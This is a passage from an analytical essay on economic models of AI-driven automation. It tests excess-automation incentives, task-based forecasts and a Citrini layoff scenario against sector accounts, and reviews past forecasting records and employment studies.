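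The model leaves out most of the balance sheet. Workers have no savings or debts, owners' lending to one another cancels out, and there is no stock of money. A stock-flow consistent model with mortgages could give a different result for the boom. Early inflation would reduce the real value of workers' debts, but lower real wages would leave them with less to make their payments. If lower interest rates worked by encouraging households to borrow, they would also increase household debt.

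### Firms that don't count one another's lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* explains why firms might automate too much even if they can all see the lost sales coming. It has one industry, with N identical firms that each have L jobs at a wage of w. Total spending on the industry's output is

D = A + λwL × [N − (1 − η) × Σα]

Here α is the fraction of its jobs that a firm automates, and Σα is the sum of these fractions across all firms. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's output. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages, for example from new jobs. A is spending from other sources.

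Automating one job therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firm that does it loses only ℓ/N, because the firms share total sales equally. It saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate, and the cost of integrating the next one is kα. A firm stops when that cost equals its own gain:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

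α = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k. It is zero for a monopoly and grows with the number of firms.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled to a wage of $100, AI does the same job for $30, so s is $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their wages, and workers spend half their income in the industry, so each automated job costs the industry $35 in sales. With seven firms, the firm that automates loses only $5 of this. If k is $100, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, although the firms would earn the most in total at 35 percent.

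Automation adds about $6.13 to profit for each job the firm originally had at 35 percent, but only $1.63 at 65 percent. Yet a firm that held back alone would earn even less, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. Its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so talking to them doesn't help.

The gap can also disappear when automation is very easy. If k were $30 instead of $100, the seven firms would automate every job even if they cooperated, because the last job would cost $30 to integrate and bring them $35 in total. Workers would be worse off than before, but no longer because the firms failed to cooperate.

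The next table applies the paper's policies to this example. The last column shows whether, according to the paper, each one corrects the firms' incentive to automate too much.

| Policy | Jobs each firm automates | Rate with the highest total profit | Corrects the incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | No |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | No |
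| Workers receive half of profits | 64% | 35% | Partly |
| Retraining raises recovered wages from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | Partly |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% for members, 65% for others | 35% | No |
| Tax of $30 per automated job | 35% | 35% | Yes |

A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. The $30 tax works because it equals the sales the other six firms lose for each automated job. Retraining narrows the gap by making more automation worthwhile. The agreement among four firms leaves the others free to automate as before, and each member would gain by breaking it.

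In the model, a basic income raises every firm's sales, but the payment doesn't depend on how many jobs a firm automates, so it doesn't change the incentive to automate. It can still make up for lost demand, as the transfer to workers did in the example economy. Preventing a slump and slowing automation may therefore require different policies.

Adding more realistic features changes the size of the gap. Falling wages narrow it, because the industry then loses less spending for each displaced worker. AI that produces more per task than a worker widens it, because each firm expects automation to win customers from its rivals, though none gains any when they all automate.

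When demand falls short in the basic model, firms produce as much as before but sell it at lower prices. In the example, sales revenue falls by about $23 for each original job. Most stock-flow consistent models tie prices to costs, so the same loss of spending would reduce output and employment instead.

The model has no debt or money, and it doesn't track where all the payments go. The $30 for AI and the cost of integrating it go to suppliers whose spending doesn't appear in the model. The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The paper relaxes this assumption, but firms in the example would still automate 61 percent of jobs if owners spent half their profits there.

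A stock-flow consistent model could include all these payments, but accounting alone would not produce the excess automation, which comes from how firms decide. A modeller could use the paper's formula as the rule for how much firms automate. In an economy with thousands of firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm would in effect ignore the sales lost through its layoffs, as firms do in Citrini's scenario.

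The paper also proposes that the trap can be recognised in data by profits shrinking during mass layoffs. American profits are growing quickly and unemployment is low, so the national figures show no sign of it yet.

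## What happens when a task-based forecast is put through the sector accounts?

In the tests so far, the labour share fell from 60 to 45 percent while the economy's capacity stayed at 100. Task-based models link the two by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. In these models, a technology that moves tasks to machines also changes how much the economy can produce.

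### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The standard task-based model comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo. In it, automation has two opposing effects on workers. Workers lose the income from the tasks that machines take over, which is the displacement effect. But production becomes cheaper, so the economy expands and needs more labour for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect.

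Suppose an insurer pays people $100 to process a claim. If a machine does it for $95, workers lose $100 of pay and the economy saves only $5. If the machine does it for $30, workers lose the same $100 but the economy saves $70, and spending that money elsewhere creates more work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation, which is the kind most likely to lower wages.

The third effect comes from new tasks for people, such as checking an AI system's decisions. These tasks raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, whereas automation alone always lowers the labour share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share settles at about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation and about 40 percent if there are none.

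Wages then follow from an identity:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

When the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the average wage falls only if output per worker rises by less than a third. This threshold follows from accounting, but how much output rises depends on the technology and on how easily machines replace people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, AI raises wages in the main case, where it complements labour, but lowers them if it is a perfect substitute.

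### Can a lower labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation usually raises wages. They prove that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, more automation lowers it but raises output by enough to increase wages.

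They estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and eleven other rich countries. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) goes with a 2.4 percent rise in wages. They estimate that the falling labour share produced about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates have a serious weakness, because they depend on the units for capital. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1 percent fall in the labour share changes wages by

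labour share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1 percent

With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $200 per hour, the formula gives a 2.2 percent rise in wages. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, it gives a 2 percent fall. Only the unit has changed, so the formula can't show whether wages would rise or fall.

Autor and Kausik also exclude falls in the labour share that come from market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found a related problem, estimating that firms' habit of targeting certain employees offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains (MIT Economics, *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*).

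Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, as the identity shows. Whether this happens with AI depends on the size of the productivity gain.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, contains the most detailed task-based forecast. It divides American workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, programmers and office staff, and all others. In the forecast, AI affects only the first group. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

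| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of labour's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
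| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The labour share is whatever capital doesn't receive, and the paper's equation for capital's share can be written as

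capital share = [0.40 + 0.60 × A × (√q − n)] × √R

Here A is the fraction of labour's tasks that AI automates, q is the cost of an automated task relative to its old cost, n is the number of new tasks per automated task, and R is the rental price of capital relative to an economy without AI. The square roots appear because the paper assumes that when a task becomes cheaper, firms use more of it but spend less on it in total.

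In the extreme scenario, A is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. An automated task costs 45 percent of what it used to, there are no new tasks, and capital costs 16 percent more. The capital share is therefore (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.67) × 1.077, or about 55 percent.

A second equation sets the supply of capital. The capital stock rises by about 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, so a 16 percent rise in the rental price increases the stock by 56 percent.

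The productivity gain is roughly 0.6 (the original labour share) times the share of tasks done with AI times the gain on each. In the substantial scenario that comes to 3 percent, which workers and capital owners divide:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in capital's rental price ≈ productivity gain

The rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent, which uses up more than half the gain and leaves wages 1.9 percent higher before the model adds unemployment. Unemployment appears because a displaced programmer can't immediately become an electrician, and because wages for cognitive work fall slowly, so firms lay people off instead.

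Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment.

The model has no demand feedback, so layoffs can't reduce sales and thereby cause more layoffs, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Its results therefore need a separate check of whether there would be enough demand for the output.

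### Who buys the output in the extreme scenario?

The paper sets 2024 output to 100, the same as in the example economy. In the extreme scenario, output reaches 149.3 at the start of 2030, compared with 112.7 without AI. Workers receive 45.2 percent of the higher output, or 67.5, which is more than the 60 they earned in 2024. Their share is smaller than it would have been without AI, but output is about a third higher, so they earn almost exactly the same amount in 2030 as they would have without AI.

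The next table applies the example economy's tax rate and spending habits to these figures and keeps government purchases at 22 percent of output. The last column uses the paper's version with scarcer capital, where the capital stock rises by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price.

| | 2024 | 2030, no AI | 2030, extreme | 2030, extreme, scarce capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 112.7 | 149.3 | 136.8 |
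| Wages | 60 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| Workers' consumption | 43.2 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 40.6 |
| Owners' consumption | 12.8 | 14.4 | 26.2 | 25.7 |
| Government purchases | 22 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 30.1 |
| Investment or net exports needed | 22 | 24.8 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| The same, as a share of output | 22% | 22% | 28% | 30% |

Household spending doesn't collapse in either version, unlike in Citrini's scenario. In the main version, it is a third higher than in 2024 and 18 percent higher than without AI, although owners do all of the extra spending.

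Even so, someone has to buy the extra output. Anthropic puts GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices. Investment or net exports would have to reach about $12.4 trillion a year, $5 trillion more than without AI. If firms kept half their after-tax profits, owners' consumption would halve, and the share of output that would have to go to investment or net exports would rise from 28 to 37 percent.

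If demand determined output, and investment and government purchases stayed at their no-AI levels, output in 2030 would be only about 99. The economy could produce 50% more than in 2024 but would sell slightly less than it did that year. So the extreme scenario could turn into a slump, but only if the investment boom did not happen.

### How much investment does the paper imply?

Korinek and colleagues don't divide output between consumption and investment. They explain in a footnote that they don't need to, partly because some of the capital may be financed from abroad. But a 56 percent larger capital stock still requires investment, and we can calculate how much from their figures.

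Capital in the model starts at about 3.5 times annual output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. On a scale where 2024 output is 100, the capital stock grows from about 375 in mid-2026 to 613 at the start of 2030.

| Mid-2026 to the start of 2030 | |
|---|---|
| Increase in the capital stock | 238 |
| Replacement of worn-out capital | 80 |
| Total investment | 318 |
| Total output | 426 |
| Investment as a share of output | 75% |

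Without AI, investment would be about 24 percent of output. The increase also comes mostly at the end. Working through the paper's equations for 2029 alone gives investment of about 145 and output of about 138, so the country would have to invest more than it produced.

In the extreme scenario, spending would therefore be far too high for the economy's output, the opposite of the problem in Citrini's scenario. With households and the government still buying almost three-quarters of output, the United States would need net imports of about $32 trillion in 2029, roughly equal to its current GDP. At the end of 2025, the rest of the world's surplus with the United States was $0.9 trillion a year.

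This doesn't break an accounting identity, since a country can invest more than it produces if foreigners supply the goods and accept claims on it in return. But it is hard to see how they could supply so much, particularly if they were building data centres too.

The calculation may overstate the cost of the equipment, because the model has only one kind of capital and holds its price constant relative to other goods. If computing equipment became much cheaper, firms could get the same capacity for less. But servers generally last about six years, so replacing them costs far more each year than the 5 percent the model assumes.

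The paper's capital supply equation comes from research on how much wealth households eventually want to hold at different rates of return. Households take decades to reach that level. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They argue that AI mainly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. That argument is reasonable for a few trillion dollars of investment, but less so for the amount assumed here.

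The research also concerns total wealth, which rises with share prices even if nobody builds another data centre.

### What if the economy can't get that much capital?

The paper tests how its results change with the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario:

| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
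| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited, at an unchanged price | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

In the main case, average wages rise by 9.7 percent but total wages barely change, because the average covers only people with jobs and unemployment is much higher.

The first row is closer to what the sector accounts allow, but it still implies that investment averages about 55 percent of output. If investment instead rose gradually by six percentage points of output, as in the accounting test, the capital stock in 2030 would be only about 5 percent larger than without AI.

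Capital would then become so expensive that firms might not automate all the tasks AI could do. In the paper, firms hand automated tasks back to people if capital's rental price rises relative to wages by more than AI's cost advantage. The paper's equations suggest that this would probably happen with only 5 percent more capital. Flight makes a similar argument about the cost of computing. Limited saving would therefore slow automation, although the machines that firms did install would earn very high returns.

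*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies this financing problem and defines "automation breakaway" as the point where saving out of income from capital and AI can pay for further automation, without any saving by workers. In the extreme scenario, owners in the example economy would save about 39 in 2030, little more than a quarter of the 145 invested in 2029, so automation would be far from breakaway.

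Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if it reduces output, because it moves income to people who save more. If the labour share in the example economy falls to 45 percent and output falls to 95, owners' saving still rises from 19.2 to about 25. But output in their model depends on the available labour, capital and AI, so lower consumption never reduces sales. In a demand-led economy, the same rise in saving could cause a slump instead of paying for machines.

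### Lower wages or fewer jobs?

Korinek and colleagues also vary how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, their pay ends up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay is 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

Whether wages are flexible or rigid makes little difference to the total wage bill. Multiplying average pay by employment gives total wages about 2 percent above the no-AI level with flexible wages and 1 percent below it with very rigid ones. The totals in the accounting test would barely change, but the balance sheets behind them could. A bank might have a few customers who can't pay their mortgages at all, or many who can pay only part. These two cases would look the same in a model with a single column for workers.

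The paper estimates that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level. If the government taxed owners to pay for this, consumption in the example economy would rise by about 6.5. The extra consumption would help if firms lacked customers, but if they lacked capital, it would reduce the output available for investment from 41.7 to about 35. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek calls monetary policy a blunt instrument for a demand shortfall caused by disruption in part of the labour market, and recommends fiscal policy instead.

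### How other task-based models settle saving and employment

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, a hypothetical planner decides how much to consume, how much to invest in computing and other capital, and how much to spend on research. The planner aims to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. Building capital quickly costs extra. Because the model covers the whole world, there are no imports, so investing more means spending less on something else.

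*GATE* thus avoids the gap in Korinek and colleagues' accounts, but like other models with a single household, it rules out a shortage of demand. It assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The second case removes their labour from production but doesn't leave any of them unable to pay rent.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work and that firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed world price. Its model has no saving or investment. Households and the government consume all output, including the part that would normally replace worn-out machines.

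These assumptions keep the model focused on public finances in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. If a government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, it loses revenue worth 0.75 percent of output when 5 percent of output moves from wages to profits. The same shift leaves revenue unchanged in the example economy, which taxes both at 20 percent.

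In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, but the deficit grows by almost 1 percent of output because public services expand along with the economy. If the government holds services constant instead, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. That improvement disappears if foreigners own the additional capital, because part of the income is then not taxed domestically.

Foreign ownership also matters in the extreme American scenario. If foreigners financed all the capital above the no-AI level, they would own 36 percent of the total. At the paper's net return of 8.3 percent, they would earn about 12 percent of American GDP each year. The accounting test assigned that income to domestic owners, so in that case it would overstate their consumption and taxes.

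### What each kind of model determines

The three kinds of model overlap, and a modeller can combine them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, for example, puts task-based production inside stock-flow consistent accounts. The table describes the usual form of each kind.

| | Stock-flow consistent | General-equilibrium | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determines | Who pays whom, and how each sector's debts and assets change | Prices, interest rates, saving and investment that fit people's goals | Which tasks machines do, and the resulting output, wages and labour share |
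| Assumes | Spending habits, financing rules and a closure, usually demand-led | What people want, what they expect, and which prices adjust slowly | What AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how much capital is available |
| Source of investment | A rule based on sales, profits and debt | Saving, with interest rates keeping the two equal | Often a capital supply equation with no matching account of saving |
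| Source of unemployment | Too little spending | Slow wages or prices, or limits on interest rates | Slow moves between occupations, if the model has unemployment at all |
| Often omits | How AI changes productivity, and limits on labour and machines | Detailed balance sheets, defaults and differences between households | Lost sales, household debt and who finances the machines |

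## How far can the result of such a test be trusted?

Arithmetic alone can show that a scenario's payments don't balance, but a result that depends on spending habits has to be judged by how well similar predictions have done. Economists have used sectoral accounts to warn of recessions since at least the 1990s, so their warnings can be compared with what happened.

### Godley's warning of 1999

By 1999 the American economy had been growing for nearly eight years, and the government's economists expected it to keep growing by 2.0 to 2.4 percent a year. Godley (1999), in *Seven Unsustainable Processes*, argued that this growth relied on private borrowing. The government had a surplus of 2.2 percent of GDP and the rest of the world had one of about 3 percent, so American households and firms had to have a combined deficit of 5.2 percent, which was a record.

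The seven processes were falling private saving, rising lending to the private sector, faster growth of the money stock, asset prices rising faster than profits, the budget surplus, the trade and income deficit with other countries, and the resulting foreign debt. The sectoral balance identity ties several of them together, so a change in one had to appear in the others, and the seven weren't independent warnings.

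The official forecast could come true only if private debt climbed from about 1.6 times disposable income to nearly 2.5 times by the end of 2008, which Godley thought implausible. He ran six projections with different paths for private borrowing, but made no short-term forecast and didn't say which projection was most likely. The table compares three of the projections with approximate official figures for what happened.

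| | Growth per year, 1998–2003 | Unemployment, 2003 | Government balance, 2003 (% of GDP) | Current account, 2003 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing keeps rising, as the official forecast implied | 2.3% | 4.8% | +2.9 | −5.8 |
| Borrowing grows more slowly | 1.5% | 6.0% | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| Share prices fall 40% and debt shrinks | −0.1% | 9.6% | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| *What happened* | *2.9%* | *6.0%* | *−5* | *−4.5* |

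A recession began in March 2001 and lasted eight months. By 2003 the private sector was roughly back in balance, as Godley had expected, but the "severe and unusually protracted recession" he had also warned of did not come. His warning assumed that the government would stick to its plans. Instead, the government's balance swung by about 7 percent of GDP, partly because the recession reduced tax revenue and partly because the government cut taxes and spent more. Nobody can say how bad the recession would have been without that swing, so the episode neither confirms nor refutes the warning.

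Other parts of the analysis were wrong. Actual growth was almost twice as fast as in the projection with the same unemployment rate, mainly because productivity rose unusually quickly. This is the most worrying error for anyone testing an AI scenario, because productivity is what AI is supposed to change.

Godley had found that the private deficit was entirely in the household sector, but in the 2001 recession firms cut back while households went on borrowing. Private debt kept rising relative to income until 2008. Godley had written that if lending kept growing for another eight years, "a sensational day of reckoning could then be at hand", but he considered such a long credit boom impossible, so he was not forecasting one. Godley and Izurieta (2002), in *Strategic Prospects and Policies for The U.S. Economy*, repeated after the recession that the growth of debt would have to end.

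His later forecasts were mixed too. In 2006 he predicted that slower household borrowing would bring a "growth recession" before 2010, meaning growth too weak to stop unemployment rising. He was right about the cause and the date, but he underestimated the severity, as output fell by about 4 percent. In 2007 he predicted that unemployment would rise and not come down again. It reached 10 percent in 2009 but was below 4 percent ten years later.

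### Who foresaw 2008?

Godley's reputation owes a good deal to *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009), in which Bezemer looked for people who had predicted the financial crisis. He counted only those who had explained their reasoning, linked a fall in house prices to a recession, published the prediction themselves and given some idea of the timing. Twelve people qualified. Bezemer found that they shared a concern with debt and with the difference between financial wealth and real assets, and concluded that accounting models had helped to anticipate the crisis.

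Bezemer recognised that some correct predictions could be luck, but he argued that lucky guessers would have had little theory in common, whereas these twelve did. This addresses random guesses, but not a school of thought that warns too often. Suppose 50 analysts study balance sheets and five of them predict a recession each year. After ten years they have made 50 predictions. If one recession occurs, someone looking for people who foresaw it will find five analysts with a common theory and miss the 45 false alarms.

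A fair test would count every warning from people who use these methods, including the wrong ones. Bezemer criticises equilibrium models for missing the crisis but does not count false alarms from people using the alternative. One forecaster on his own list, the investment newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, was already predicting in 2001, years before the crisis, that a housing bubble would collapse into a deep recession. In City AM's *Ignore the cranks*, a finance modeller makes the same objection, arguing that with so many cranks saying so many things, one of them is bound to be right.

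The list is also better evidence for watching debt than for using any particular kind of model, because it includes a stockbroker, a property commentator and two followers of the Austrian school, which has little in common with Godley's Keynesian economics. Zezza and Zezza credit stock-flow consistent work with timely warnings of both the 2001 and 2007 recessions, but Gennaro Zezza co-wrote the 2006 forecast with Godley, so their assessment isn't independent.

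All these warnings were about borrowing, so they give some reason to trust a test of how long household debt can sustain spending. They provide very little evidence about whether layoffs lead to more automation.

### The Bank of England's model

A model can also be useful without predicting when something will happen. In *A dynamic model of financial balances for the United Kingdom*, Burgess, Burrows and colleagues (2016) built one to examine what would follow from a given shock. They were responding to central banks' standard models from before 2008, which had little or no role for financial flows.

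The model has six sectors: households, non-financial companies, the government, banks, insurers and pension funds together, and the rest of the world. It uses British data from 1987 onwards. The economists gave it five kinds of shock:

- banks have to hold more capital
- lending suddenly stops
- investment changes
- house prices rise
- the government spends more or taxes less

The equations show how a rise in house prices would spread. Buyers need larger mortgages, and new mortgages encourage housebuilding. Owners feel richer and spend more. Mortgage debt also rises, so the households that are spending more owe more interest in later years. A model that recorded only spending and output would leave out this debt.

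*Financial Stocks and Flows in the time of Covid 19* (2022) uses a similar model to examine how far government support offset the pandemic's damage to the British economy.

The Bank's model could not test Citrini's scenario without major changes. Its production function keeps the labour share constant, so wages can't fall relative to output. Even if a modeller replaced that equation, companies in the model would pay the extra profits as dividends to pension funds, insurers and foreigners. British households would benefit only through their pensions, and there would still be no class of owners deciding how much to spend.

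### Criticisms and replies

Burgess and colleagues list the Lucas critique among the drawbacks of their approach. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Large-scale automation could also change behaviour in ways that break these relationships. For example, past figures on how the unemployed spend come mostly from people who expected to find similar work again, which workers displaced by automation may not expect.

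In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, well-paid workers who lose their jobs live off their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. A model with a fixed propensity to consume cannot reproduce this delay. If the labour share in the example economy falls to 45 percent and workers first spend 95 percent of their after-tax income, output is about 91. If they then cut back to 85 percent, output drops to about 85. A model with the usual 90 percent would give 88 throughout and miss the delay that would mislead a government watching the figures.

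The usual reply is to run the model with several spending rules, which is sensible if they cover a wide enough range. Defenders of general-equilibrium models reply instead that their models start from people's preferences, and Burgess and colleagues accept that the parameters describing preferences should stay the same when policy changes. But general-equilibrium models of automation also depend on how slowly wages adjust, or how much owners value wealth for its own sake, and nobody has measured either during a mass displacement of workers.

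A more basic complaint is that these models have many parameters and weak tests. Godley fitted his equation for private spending to 113 quarters of data, then used it to predict the next five. The largest error was about 0.6 percent, but the predictions used the actual income, borrowing and share prices for those quarters, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Godley himself wrote of "how little is really known" about several key relationships.

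A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will predict the effects of automation correctly. In the example economy, very different gaps between workers' and owners' propensities to consume fit the original year equally well, but they give outputs from 84 to 97 once the labour share falls to 45 percent. A modeller can't identify the right gap using data from a period when the labour share barely moved. Modellers could still test their models more than is common, for example by estimating a model on data up to 1999 and publishing its predictions for 2001 and 2008.

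Objections to using broad sectors go back at least to 1978, when the economist Alan Blinder criticized an earlier version of Godley's equation for combining households' consumption with firms' investment. He argued that no known theory of consumption or investment would justify this. Godley replied that the details could be left out because the private sector's financial assets were small and fairly stable relative to its income, so its total spending had to follow its total income.

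That may be good enough for a credit boom, but it doesn't work for an automation scenario. If 15 of the example economy's income moves from wages to profits, total private income is still 80 after tax, so Godley's equation would predict no change in spending. The American model with the best-known forecasting record would therefore have shown no harm from Citrini's scenario, because it has one column where the scenario needs at least two. Splitting the household sector, as *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* does, fixes this.

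The last weakness is the treatment of prices and new products. Godley's main projection assumed inflation of 2.1 percent. A modeller could add a better price equation but could not list what people will want to buy in 2035. If new products led owners to spend 50 percent of their after-tax income instead of 40, output with a labour share of 45 percent would be about 96 instead of 88. A test that holds spending habits fixed excludes any such change, which is a strong assumption over ten years.

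### Citrini's autumn of 2026 and the real one

Citrini's scenario gives dates and figures, so people can check it against events as they happen. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction, and missing a date by a year wouldn't refute the mechanism. But some of its markers for autumn 2026 are far from what happened.

| | Citrini's scenario | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings, October 2026 | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
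| Unemployed people per opening | 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Unemployment, October 2026 | About 5.5% (implied) | 4.1% |
| White-collar openings | Falling sharply | Rising in October |
| Nominal GDP growth | Mid to high single digits | 6% in the year to the third quarter |
| Corporate profits | Record | Record |
| Share prices | Peak in October | Peak in October |
| Saving rate | Rising by February 2027 | Up from 3.6% to 4.1% in October |
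| Labour share | Falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% by mid-2028 | 49.6% in the third quarter, on a different measure |

The scenario doesn't include an unemployment rate for October. The table's 5.5 percent comes from multiplying the scenario's job openings by its ratio of unemployed people to openings, which gives about 9.4 million unemployed people, and dividing that by a labour force of roughly 170 million.

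The scenario was most clearly wrong about the labour market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) puts October's openings more than 2 million above the scenario's figure. Openings also rose in white-collar industries, contrary to Citrini's scenario. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services. Layoffs were near a record low, at 1 percent of employment. However, hiring was weak and fewer people were quitting, which usually means workers are less sure of finding another job. If firms are replacing people by not filling vacancies, the effect would appear in hiring before it appeared in layoffs.

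Share prices match the scenario's timing but not the events it describes. In Citrini's version, AI suppliers keep reporting record sales while the consumer economy weakens. In reality, shares in AI companies fell that autumn while the economy grew strongly. The fall seems to reflect doubts about the profits from AI more than fear of its effect on customers.

The labour share figure of 49.6 percent isn't comparable with Citrini's 46 percent. The 49.6 percent is pay as a share of gross domestic income, which was only a little above 50 percent in 2024, when Citrini's measure was 56 percent. The labour share has fallen by perhaps one or two points in nearly two years, but it would have to fall by about 2.5 points a year to match the scenario.

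The rise in saving fits Citrini's account of professionals who fear for their jobs, but falling share prices could explain it equally well, and the figure covers only one month.

Strong GDP and record profits can't distinguish Citrini's scenario from Flight's optimistic reply, because both would be expected under either. Weak spending by workers can't either, because a lower labour share reduces it whether output or investment adjusts. Tax revenue is more informative because, in the example economy, it falls by 12 percent if output drops and doesn't change if investment fills the gap. Citrini's scenario happens to have federal revenue 12 percent below the official projection in early 2028. The real figure would need careful interpretation, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than profits, so a lower labour share would reduce revenue even without a slump.

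Testing whether the displacement loop reinforces itself would take data on individual firms, because none of these figures would show whether firms whose sales fall go on to replace more staff with AI than similar firms whose sales hold up.

### What the employment studies can't exclude

Studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI could miss a good deal of displacement, as Meng and Chen show. Most of these studies find no clear loss of jobs in the exposed occupations, but this is weaker evidence against Citrini than it seems.

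The calculation starts with American workers' reports that they save a little over a third of an hour for each hour they work with generative AI. An occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI would therefore save about 3.6 percent of its working time. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employment in the occupation would be about 3.6 percent lower.

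They then used data from the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate two existing comparisons, one following a design by the Budget Lab at Yale and the other a design by the economist Bharat Chandar. The table shows the largest employment loss that each comparison cannot rule out for the same occupation, which does 10 percent of its work with AI.

| | Largest loss the data allow | Loss under full conversion |
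|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Chandar design | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Full conversion can't be ruled out in either case, because the data are consistent with an even bigger loss. But it is near the pessimistic end of the range, and the central estimates point slightly the other way, with employment in the more exposed occupations growing 1.3 and 0.6 percent more than in the others.

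The Budget Lab result is also borderline. An earlier version of one variant excluded full conversion, but the exclusion disappeared when Meng and Chen raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost 2 million. They acknowledge that they made several of their choices after seeing the results.

The least certain step is the link between exposure and use. Exposure measures which tasks AI could do or has been seen doing, not how many hours people spend using AI. The calculation assumes that those hours rise in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, they seem to rise only about a quarter as fast. If that were also true of detailed occupations, the studies would rule out even less.

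Meng and Chen don't convert the more alarming figures for young workers to the same scale, because the published data don't allow it. One study they cite finds a 19 percent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Part of that gap predates generative AI, and similar declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so AI may not have caused all of it.

Better surveys would remove some of this uncertainty. Meng and Chen want employment trackers to publish the hours people work with AI in each occupation, along with the weights used in each comparison. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, AI use rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of American working hours. If that share keeps rising, full conversion would mean larger job losses, which would be easier to detect with the same surveys.
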